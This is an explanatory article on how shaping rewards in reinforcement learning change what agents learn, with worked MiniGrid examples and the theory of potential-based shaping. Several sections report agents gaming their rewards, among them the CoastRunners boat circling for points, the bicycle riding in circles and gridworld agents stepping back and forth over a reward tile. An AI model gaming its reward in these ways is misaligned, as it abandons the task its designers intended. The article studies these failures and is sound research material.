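# How rewards for intermediate events and actions change what reinforcement learning agents learn

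## How an agent learns from reward, and why designers add more of it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment, such as a maze, a video game, or a robot's limbs and the room around them. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Because nobody shows the agent the right action, designers have to express what they want through the reward. They often add rewards or penalties for things other than reaching the goal, such as a bonus for reaching a half-way point, a small penalty for every second that passes, or a penalty for bumping into a wall. These additions can help the agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't, but they can also make no difference to the result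 or teach the agent something its designer did not want.

### States, returns and Q-values

A *state*, s, is the agent's situation at one moment. In a maze, it might include the square the agent occupies, the direction it faces and whether it carries a key. An *action*, a, is a move available to the agent. At each time step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and enters the next state, s′. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action.

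The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward on the first step counts in full, a reward on the second counts γ times its size, a reward on the third γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Discounting therefore favours quick routes to a reward even when there is no penalty for taking longer.

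The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Agents can learn Q-values because of the Bellman equation, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The equation sets the Q-value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states if chance affects which one follows. An agent with correct Q-values doesn't need to plan ahead. It can follow the *greedy policy*, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

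### One update, with numbers

At the start the agent has only guesses, often all zero. Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one guess after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated value among the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the difference in the square brackets is the error of the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

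In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. The agent steps onto the goal and receives a reward of 1. The episode then ends, so there is no next-state value to add and the target is 1. The estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.5.

In the next episode the agent follows the same path. The second-to-last step gives no reward, but the highest estimate in the state it leads to is now 0.5. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for the second-to-last step rises from 0 to 0.225. The reward at the goal now affects the estimate one step further back. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the true Q-values.

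A table of estimates is enough for a small maze but not for a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the state as input and outputs one estimated Q-value per action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between estimate and target. The agent stores its steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it can use one experience in many updates and a run of nearly identical consecutive steps does not dominate the training. To keep exploring, the agent sometimes acts at random instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated Q-value. In the Atari experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. Later versions of DQN add a target network, a second copy of the network that computes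 the Q-values used in the target. The program refreshes this copy only at intervals, so the target does not shift with every update.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO alternates between collecting fresh experience with the current policy and updating that policy. It clips the training objective so that raising or lowering an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, improves the objective no further.

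DQN can learn repeatedly from a single lucky success in its buffer, whereas PPO makes a few passes over a batch of experience and then collects a new one. A reward that helps one algorithm may therefore not help the other.

### MiniGrid and its task reward

Much of the evidence on reward design comes from grid worlds, which are small enough for a person to follow every move and often to work out the correct Q-values by hand. MiniGrid is a widely used public family of grid worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes each world as a rectangle of tiles that are either empty or hold an object such as a wall, a key or the goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. By default, an action always has the same effect in the same situation.

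The worlds are harder than they look because the agent usually sees only the part of the grid in front of it. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) also points out that most of the tasks generate a new room for every episode, so memorising one route does not help. The tasks range from an empty room with a goal square, through lava rivers with a single safe crossing, to DoorKey, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and then walk to the goal. Researchers still train agents on all of these tasks, for instance in *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025).

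The *task reward* is the reward that encodes the task itself. For DoorKey, the documentation page by the organisation that maintains MiniGrid, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives it as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

on success and 0 on failure. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps earns 0.91, one that needs 50 earns 0.55, and one that arrives on the very last step earns 0.1. Running out of time pays nothing, and neither does walking into lava in the tasks that have it, as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. The slowest success thus still beats any failure.

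The *task measure* is the number people use to judge the agent's success, such as the share of episodes in which it reaches the goal. It can differ from the reward, and the agent never needs to receive it. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in every episode but takes 60 of the 100 steps allowed, for an average reward of 0.46. Another reaches the goal in only half its episodes but takes just 10 steps when it does, for an average of 0.455. Their average rewards are almost equal, but the first agent reaches the goal twice as often.

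Human scores are ambiguous in the same way. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had ten people play a four-room task in Miniworld, the three-dimensional counterpart to MiniGrid. Most averaged around 0.9 over ten episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.05, but one averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.28. Nine quick successes and one complete failure would produce about that spread. The average alone would also fit a player who was a little slow every time.

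### The example grid

The running example is a simplified DoorKey, in which the agent needs a key to open a locked door and reach the goal behind it. Every *basic action*, meaning a single move such as a step forward, a turn or a pickup, takes one time step. On the shortest route, the agent picks up the key with its fourth action and reaches the goal with its tenth. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, without MiniGrid's deduction for the steps taken. The discount factor is 0.9.

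On the shortest route the reward arrives on the tenth step, after nine discounts, so prompt completion is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 at the start. The value of the best action grows as the agent gets nearer:

| Position on the shortest route | Steps still to take | Q-value of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0.387 |
| About to pick up the key | 7 | 0.531 |
| Key in hand | 6 | 0.590 |
| Half-way from key to goal | 3 | 0.810 |
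| Next to the goal | 1 | 1.000 |

If the first move is wrong and takes one more step to undo, the route becomes 12 steps long and the return falls to 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314. The correct Q-values at the start are therefore 0.387 for the right first move and 0.314 for the wrong one, and a greedy agent that had them would walk straight to the key. This reward already makes the shortest route the best one, but the Q-values are difficult to learn.

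### Why one reward at the goal is hard to learn from

Until the agent reaches the goal for the first time, it has nothing to learn from. Every reward and every estimate is 0, so the updates change nothing. The first success has to come by chance. If the agent picks among MiniGrid's seven actions at random, and only one is right at each step, the odds against making ten right moves in a row are about 282 million to one. The real odds are much better, because an episode lasts longer than ten steps and the agent can reach the key, the door and the goal by a less direct path, but they worsen quickly as the grid grows. The Farama Foundation offers DoorKey in sizes from 5×5 to 16×16 and attributes its difficulty for classical algorithms to the sparse reward. *Rank the Episodes* describes two other groups of MiniGrid tasks as extremely difficult for reinforcement learning alone, for the same reason.

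Every failed attempt receives a task reward of 0, even one that a person watching would call nearly right. An agent that fetches the key, opens the door and runs out of time one square short of the goal receives the same reward as an agent that spends the whole episode turning on the spot.

Even when an agent succeeds, it learns little at first. If a Q-learning agent updates each estimate once, in the order in which it takes the steps, the first success changes only the estimate for the last step, and the second also changes the estimate for the step before it. The estimate for the first step of the route doesn't change until the tenth success. With α = 0.5, it is then about 0.0004, while the correct value is 0.387. A replay buffer speeds this up considerably because DQN can train on the same successful steps many times, but the buffer must first contain a success.

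The difference between good and bad moves also shrinks as the goal gets farther away. If the goal were 50 steps away, reaching it without a detour would be worth 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.006 at the start, and the gap between the right first move and a two-step detour would be about 0.001. A neural network's ordinary errors can easily be larger than that. Raising γ to 0.99 lifts the value to 0.61, but the detour then reduces the return by only 2% instead of 19%. Mnih and colleagues mention much longer delays, with thousands of steps between an action and its reward.

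Curriculum learning, in which the agent practises on easier versions of the task first, is one way to address this without changing the task reward. The Farama Foundation suggests DoorKey for experiments with curriculum learning, and *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* notes that people have solved MiniGrid's multi-room task by adding rooms gradually. However, a curriculum requires easier versions of the task and a person or program to put them in order.

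### Paying the agent on the way

The more direct remedy is to reward progress. A *shaping reward* is any reward that the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. In training, the agent receives the *training reward*, which is the task reward plus all the shaping rewards. Adding shaping rewards in MiniGrid takes only a small code change, since users can overwrite the function that computes the reward.

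In the example grid, a bonus for picking up the key would give the agent something to learn from after 4 correct moves instead of 10. If one action in seven is again correct at each step, an agent acting at random has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of making those four moves in a row. Once the agent has learned to fetch the key, it starts its search for the goal from much closer.

The update rule has a single reward term, r, which in training is the task reward plus the bonus. A unit of bonus therefore moves the estimates exactly as much as a unit of task reward does. The agent learns Q-values for this combined training reward, and its greedy policy is the best one for that sum, which may not be the best one for the task. One family of additions, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a bonus or penalty that a designer picks by hand has no such guarantee. Whether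 it does harm depends on its size, how often the agent can collect it and what else the agent could do with its time. The later sections add one reward at a time to this grid and compare the return from each new behaviour with the return from going straight to the goal.

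## Deciding which events are goals and which are only means

Before choosing any numbers, a designer can list the events that could carry a reward and ask of each whether people want it for itself or only because it leads to something else. In the example grid, with its key, locked door and goal, the events fall into four types:

| Event | Type | Does it matter for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | Task outcome | Yes |
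| Picking up the key | Sub-goal | No, the agent only needs the key to open the door |
| Opening the door | Sub-goal | No, the door is only in the way |
| Bumping into a wall | Mishap | Not in a simulation, where it only wastes a step, but perhaps on a real robot |
| Turning or stepping forward | Basic action | No, unless time or energy is scarce |

One way to decide whether an event matters in itself or is only a means is to imagine the agent reaching the goal with and without it, and ask whether anyone would care about the difference. If the door were already open, an agent could ignore the key and still do the task perfectly, so picking up the key is only a means. But a real robot's owner would mind if it dented two walls on its way to the goal, so collisions matter in themselves and a penalty for them belongs in the task reward.

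Designers can easily leave something that matters out of the reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto include an exercise about this in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. A robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while its designer sees no improvement. Every escape earns the same 1 however long it takes, so a robot that always gets out eventually gains no extra reward by escaping faster. The designer wanted speed but didn't include it in the reward. In the example grid, the discount factor favors speed.

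The outcome itself can be hard to describe. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The researchers blame such behaviour on the description of the task rather than the learning algorithm.

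### Sutton and Barto's advice

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what they want, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should receive reward only for winning. If it also received reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when that loses the game. They would put what the designer already knows about how to achieve the goal into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

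Following the advice strictly in the example grid means rewarding only the first row of the table. That leaves just the task reward, which is hard to learn from. The problem is worse in harder tasks. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) notes that most practical algorithms need extensive reward engineering to solve challenging tasks. It also proves that some shaping rewards reduce the amount of experience an agent needs.

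Even Sutton and Barto's own examples leave room for interpretation. They suggest rewarding a robot arm for each object it places and adding a small penalty for jerky movement. If people want smooth movement for its own sake, the penalty is part of the task. If they want it only because a jerky arm drops things, the penalty encourages a means. Their advice to reward goals rather than means is a good rule for the task reward, but a designer who adds shaping rewards needs to know how much harm rewarding a means can do, and whether keeping the reward small makes it safe.

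### A small payment with the worst possible result

A small payment is not always safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an environment that has only three states and two actions, move and stay:

| State | Task reward per step there | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
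| Means | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains |
| Goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

M is large and ε is small. The task never ends, and people judge the agent by its long-run average task reward per step.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the means and one at the goal. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0. The worst policy, going to the means and staying there, averages −1.

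Now suppose that, to encourage the agent to pass through the means, the designer gives it a reward of M/20 = 5 there in training instead of −1. An agent that keeps going round earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. An agent that stays at the means earns 5 per step, nearly five times as much. Training for the highest average reward therefore produces the policy with the lowest possible task reward, worse than never leaving the common state.

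The payment is only a twentieth of the reward at the goal, but the agent can collect it on every step, while it reaches the goal only once in 102. If the goal were easier to get back to, the same payment would do no harm:

| ε | Average steps per round | Training reward per step, going round | Training reward per step, staying at the means | Average task reward of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
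| 0.01 | 102 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 4.77 | 5 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 8.75 | 5 | 8.25 |

The switch comes at ε = 1/19, where a round takes 21 steps and earns 21 times the intermediate reward. Raising M does not change this threshold, because the intermediate reward, M/20, rises in proportion. With ε = 0.01, going round remains the better choice only if the designer keeps the intermediate reward below 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

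### Confusing reward with value

The *value* of a state is the Q-value of the best action there. In the example grid, the state with the key in hand has a value of 0.590, although holding the key earns no task reward. All of that value comes from the goal six steps away. A designer who sees the key as valuable and therefore rewards the agent for it is making a general mistake, which is to treat value as if it were reward.

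In a task that never ends, the total reward can grow without limit, so Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value by how far future rewards exceed the best long-run average. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the value of the means is about 97 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the goal is about 99 higher. The means is almost as valuable as the goal because it is one step from the goal, even though the agent loses 1 by being there.

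By their definition, a training reward conflates reward and value if

c × training reward + k = (1 − β) × task reward + β × value

in every state, for some positive number c, some constant k and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the training reward is pure value. The constants c and k are there because rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to every step, does not change which policy has the highest average.

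The reward of 5 at the means corresponds to a β of about 0.06, and in this environment any β above roughly 0.02 makes the agent stay at the means. The theorem extends this to any degree of conflation. If β is at least a fixed β\* > 0, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that maximises the training reward has an average task reward of −1. The proof establishes this for M above 9/β\*² and ε below β\*/3. For β\* = 0.06, M must be above 2,500 for the proof to apply, but the agent in the example already fails at M = 100.

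The theorem says that for any degree of conflation, there is an environment in which that degree is disastrous. In a particular environment, though, a slight conflation can be harmless. For example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of 0.01 leaves the best policy unchanged.

Marklund and colleagues mainly study rewards that a program learns from people's choices. People often choose between two courses of action by considering where each will lead. If a program assumes that they are judging only the rewards along the way, it can mistake value for reward. In the extreme case, where people compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β = 1. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, the agent then ends up at the means for any M above about 1.01. A designer who writes rewards by hand makes the same mistake if they reward each state according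 to how close it seems to success.

### How far the result reaches

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake. The first is that some high-reward states can't be visited often. The second is that the agent can often visit some states that have high value but a reward well below average. In the three-state example, the long wait in the common state keeps the agent from returning to the goal often, while it can stay at the means as long as it likes. Real training environments can also let an agent collect the same reward repeatedly. In the boat-racing game that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the agent went in circles to hit the same targets.

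The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. For evidence from a more complex environment, they cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a version of DQN that also learns from demonstrations. The agent did not receive the game's score. Its reward came from a neural network trained on comparisons between short clips of play.

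In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but one agent went to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high at a position from which people expected progress, and the agent could keep collecting it indefinitely by staying there. This fits both properties, since completing the level ends the game. However, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent behaviour of this kind only when they froze the reward network, which prevented new feedback from correcting it.

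In most grid-world tasks, unlike the three-state example, the episode ends at the goal and the agent discounts later rewards instead of averaging them. Suppose the agent in the example grid earns 0.05, again a twentieth of the reward at the goal, for every step on which it holds the key and has not yet finished. Once it stands next to the goal, it can step forward and earn 1, or wait. Waiting forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ is above 0.95. The agent therefore finishes the task with γ = 0.9, where waiting is worth 0.5, but never finishes with γ = 0.99, where waiting is worth 5.

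Discounting helps here, but ending the episode at the goal does not, because the agent can't return to the goal and gives up every reward it could still have collected by reaching it. A time limit helps a little. If the episode stops after 100 steps, waiting to the end is worth about 3.0 instead of 5, which is still three times the reward for finishing. An agent that knows the current time step does best to wait until the last possible step and then move onto the goal, which is worth about 3.4. It would reach the goal in every episode, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would not notice that it took 100 steps instead of 10.

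Episodes also change the effect of the constant k in the definition. Adding 0.05 to the reward on every step doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but in an episode that ends at the goal, it rewards the agent for staying away from the goal. A training reward can therefore count as harmless under the definition and still teach the agent to avoid the goal in an episodic task.

All of these failures depend on a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. If it could be rewarded for the key only once per episode, it would gain nothing by waiting next to the goal.

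### Why potential-based shaping escapes the problem

Potential-based shaping also gives the agent information about value. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which usually expresses how near the state is to the goal. When the agent goes from s to s′, it receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in addition to the task reward. It therefore gains reward for reaching a better state and loses it when it leaves for a worse one.

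The three-state example shows the difference. Let the potential of each state be its value, so that the common state has 0, the means 97 and the goal 99, and leave out discounting because the task uses average reward. The agent earns 97 for entering the means, 2 for going on to the goal and −99 for returning to the common state, which adds up to 0. Staying at the means earns 97 − 97 = 0. Paying the value itself on every step has a very different effect:

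| Behaviour | Task reward per step | Task reward plus value | Task reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round | 0.97 | 2.89 | 0.97 |
| Staying at the means | −1 | 96 | −1 |
| Staying in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column ranks the three behaviours exactly as the task reward does. With discounting, the shaping rewards no longer cancel to 0, but they still add the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. In tasks with episodes, this requires a suitable potential at the end of each episode, normally 0. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), single steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. A designer who sees these positive rewards in a training log has therefore not necessarily found a fault.

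The original proof was for discounted returns, whereas Marklund and colleagues use average reward. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best policy for the original reward can also be recovered in the average-reward setting. The paper also tests what happens when the designer's advice is wrong. In one example, a cleaning robot looking for trash is advised to keep a person in view because trash tends to appear near people. Keeping people in view is only a means, and a robot that always did so would let trash build up elsewhere. In experiments with R-learning, a relative of Q-learning for average reward, agents that received imperfect advice as shaping rewards still learned the best policy, and did so faster than agents without advice. Agents that had to obey the advice did not learn the best policy.

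Potential-based shaping is also close to what Sutton and Barto recommend. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, this shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the initial value estimates. The designer's knowledge reaches the agent through the reward, but it acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead use the agent's current value estimates as the potential, and report faster training for a value-based agent on Atari games.

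If the potential is exactly right, the training reward becomes the optimal advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. At the start of the example grid, the right first move would earn 0 and the wrong one about −0.07. The agent could then act perfectly by comparing immediate rewards, without looking ahead. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that Q-learning needed less experience with this reward than with the original one.

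They also found that the protection can disappear if a program estimates the advantage directly and makes errors. The errors may add up to a positive reward around some loop, and an agent that does not discount will then go round it for ever. If every loop loses reward, the agent will always try to end the episode, even when it should continue. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the sum of the estimated advantages with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. Their performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them.

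An error in the potential can slow learning, but it cannot make waiting with the key more rewarding than reaching the goal. If the designer of the example grid badly overrates the key, the agent receives too much reward when it picks the key up. That excess cancels out over the episode as long as every shaping reward is a difference between potentials.

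## Paying for sub-goals

A *sub-goal bonus* is a shaping reward for an event on the way to the goal, such as picking up the key or opening the door. The designer must decide which event earns the bonus, how large it is, how soon after the event the agent receives it, and whether the agent can earn it more than once per episode. Repetition is the first concern because a bonus the agent can collect repeatedly may be worth more than the goal.

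### Bonuses the agent can earn again

MiniGrid has a drop action, so an agent that has picked up the key can put it down and pick it up again. Suppose the designer of the example grid pays a bonus b for every pickup. Each repetition takes two steps. An agent that already holds the key and keeps repeating this earns b on its second step from now, its fourth, its sixth and so on. With γ = 0.9, this is worth

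0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

Walking on to the goal takes six steps and is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Repeating is therefore better once b exceeds about 0.125, an eighth of the reward at the goal.

A single repetition leads to the same threshold. It delays the goal by two steps, which takes 19% off 0.590, or about 0.112, and it earns a bonus worth 0.9b. If the bonus is worth more than the delay costs, the agent gains by repeating once. It then holds the key in the same place as before, so it gains by repeating again, and it never stops. Without a time limit, no size of bonus makes it best to collect a few extra payments and then finish. The best behaviour switches all at once, as the returns from the start of the episode show:

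| Bonus b | Training return, straight to the goal | Training return, repeating for ever | Task reward of the better behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.424 | 0.192 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.497 | 0.576 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.752 | 1.918 | 0 |

A bonus that is safe in one grid can fail in another. If the goal were 20 steps from the key instead of 6, the threshold would fall from 0.125 to 0.029. If instead earning the bonus again took 10 steps rather than 2, the threshold would rise from 0.125 to 0.99. In the original grid with γ = 0.99, it would be 0.019, because delaying the goal then reduces its discounted value very little.

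*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent can collect an intermediate reward repeatedly without an object to pick up. It earns 100 for arriving at a certain square and 10 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.9. The square is next to a wall, and when the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is and the environment counts this as arriving again. Doing this for ever is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the greedy policy never goes to the goal.

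Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable bonuses small compared with the reward at the goal. How small they should be depends on the discount factor, as it did for the agent rewarded on every step for holding the key.

They also tested a repeatable bonus in a small version of Pacman, where the agent wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it. The ghost always takes the shortest path to the agent. Winning earned 10 and losing cost 10. Some agents also earned a reward for each pellet, which they could eat only once, and one group earned an additional 1 for every step they survived. All of them learned with Q-learning, and the win rates come from 1,000 test games per setting:

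| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Wins after 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding agents for eating pellets made them learn much sooner, although agents without this bonus had almost caught up by the end. Rewarding survival hurt far more than the pellet bonus helped. Those agents concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and it eventually caught them. Survival is necessary for winning, but ten steps of dodging give as much reward as a win before discounting. Their win rate was still rising when training stopped, so slow learning may explain some of the gap.

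### Three agents that went in circles

Researchers have encountered the problem of repeatable rewards since the 1990s. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that bases its target on the action the agent actually takes next and passes each reward back over several recent steps. Because the agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, they added a reward for riding towards the goal.

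The agent learned to ride in circles. It received the extra reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal, and no penalty on the half that took it away. Each full circle therefore gave it a net reward and returned it to where it could collect the same reward again. A reward for getting closer needs a matching penalty for moving away, which potential-based shaping provides. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

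The best-known case came 17 years later. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, although most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

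The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movements to hit each target just as the target reappeared. On the way it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, without needing to finish the race. OpenAI also reported that no boat could reach such a score by completing the course normally, so the agent had found the more rewarding behaviour. OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used.

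Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind later treated the points for targets as a shaping reward that had changed the best policy, which is fair if the task is to finish the race. But the points came from the game's own score, which its makers wrote for human players, most of whom want to finish a race anyway. OpenAI had not added them to help an agent that was already earning a reward for finishing.

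*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of the boat race small enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight tiles, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point on every step of a 100-step episode. The task measure, which the agent never receives, is its clockwise motion around the track minus its anticlockwise motion.

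A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. The agent can also step onto an arrow tile, step back off and step on again. Four such repetitions take eight steps and also earn 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. The two behaviours earn exactly the same:

| Behaviour over 100 steps | Training reward | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Going round the track | 50 | 12.5 |
| Stepping back and forth over one arrow | 50 | 0 |

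Leike and colleagues trained two agents on this grid for a million steps each. One used Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements. The other used A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does, but without clipping the changes. They ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents earned a high training reward by going back and forth instead of completing the race.

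This reward gave the intended and unwanted behaviours the same return, whereas the reward in CoastRunners favoured the unwanted one. Stepping back and forth is presumably easier to discover, since the agent needs to learn the right action on just two tiles, and once it has, racing earns it nothing extra. A penalty of 3 for leaving an arrow tile backwards would have removed the tie.

All of these algorithms are old as of 2026, but a stronger one would not have solved the problem. The agents on the bicycle and in the lagoon found behaviour that earned more reward than the intended behaviour, so an algorithm better at maximising reward would have been at least as likely to find it.

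### How large a one-time bonus can be

A *one-time bonus* is a sub-goal bonus that the agent can earn at most once per episode. The program has to keep track of whether it has already given the bonus, and the agent usually has to as well. With a one-time bonus for the key, an agent that drops the key and picks it up again gains nothing and loses two steps.

A one-time bonus can still change the agent's route. Suppose the designer of the example grid offers b for visiting a checkpoint, and the agent can get there on its fourth step. The checkpoint is off the shortest route, so a trip to the goal that includes it takes 14 steps instead of 10. That trip is worth

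0.9³b + 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.729b + 0.254

at the start, and going straight to the goal is worth 0.387. The detour is better when b exceeds about 0.183. An agent with a bonus of 0.2 would thus reach the goal in every episode and take 40% longer than necessary every time. Its success rate would again not show the delay.

A checkpoint can also be a dead end. Imagine a room that locks behind the agent, with a bonus inside and the goal outside. Entering it is worth 0.729b and nothing more, which beats going to the goal when b is above 0.531. The agent then gives up the task for a single payment of about half the reward at the goal. The lowest bonus that changes the best behaviour depends on both the event and the discount factor:

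| Event that earns the bonus | Threshold with γ = 0.9 | Threshold with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, without limit | 0.125 | 0.019 |
| Checkpoint that adds 4 steps, once | 0.183 | 0.037 |
| Checkpoint that adds 10 steps, once | 0.346 | 0.090 |
| Checkpoint in a dead end, once | 0.531 | 0.941 |

With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, a bonus about a fifth to a quarter as large is enough to make the agent take a detour, because delaying the goal reduces its value less. The dead end, however, requires a larger bonus, because entering it means losing the goal, which the agent values more highly with γ = 0.99.

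Even a bonus for something the agent has to do anyway can cause a small detour. Suppose the agent could grab the key from the wrong side on its third step instead of its fourth, but would then need nine more steps to reach the goal instead of six. It would receive the bonus one step earlier and the reward at the goal two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the detour gives a higher discounted return when b exceeds about 0.91. Few designers would make the bonus for the key nearly as large as the reward at the goal, so a one-time bonus for the key is safe across a wide range of sizes in this grid.

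### Bonuses on every route to the goal

Zhai and colleagues study when one-time bonuses speed up learning and when they make the agent learn the wrong behavior. They call a sub-goal *one-way* if the agent can visit it at most once per episode. Eating a pellet is one-way because the pellet doesn't come back. Picking up the key in MiniGrid is one-way only if the agent can't drop it, so the agent in their experiments has no drop action.

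In the simplest case, every route to the goal passes through the same one-way sub-goals in the same order. Zhai and colleagues prove that adding bonuses of any positive size for these sub-goals leaves the shortest route as the best one. The proof treats each sub-goal as a single state, so it doesn't cover the key that the agent can grab from two sides, because holding the key on one side is a different state from holding it on the other.

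The bonuses also reduce the work of computing the values. Zhai and colleagues measure this with *value iteration*, a method that has a complete description of the environment and doesn't need to explore. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and then updates all the states at once, in repeated sweeps:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r + γV(s′) ]

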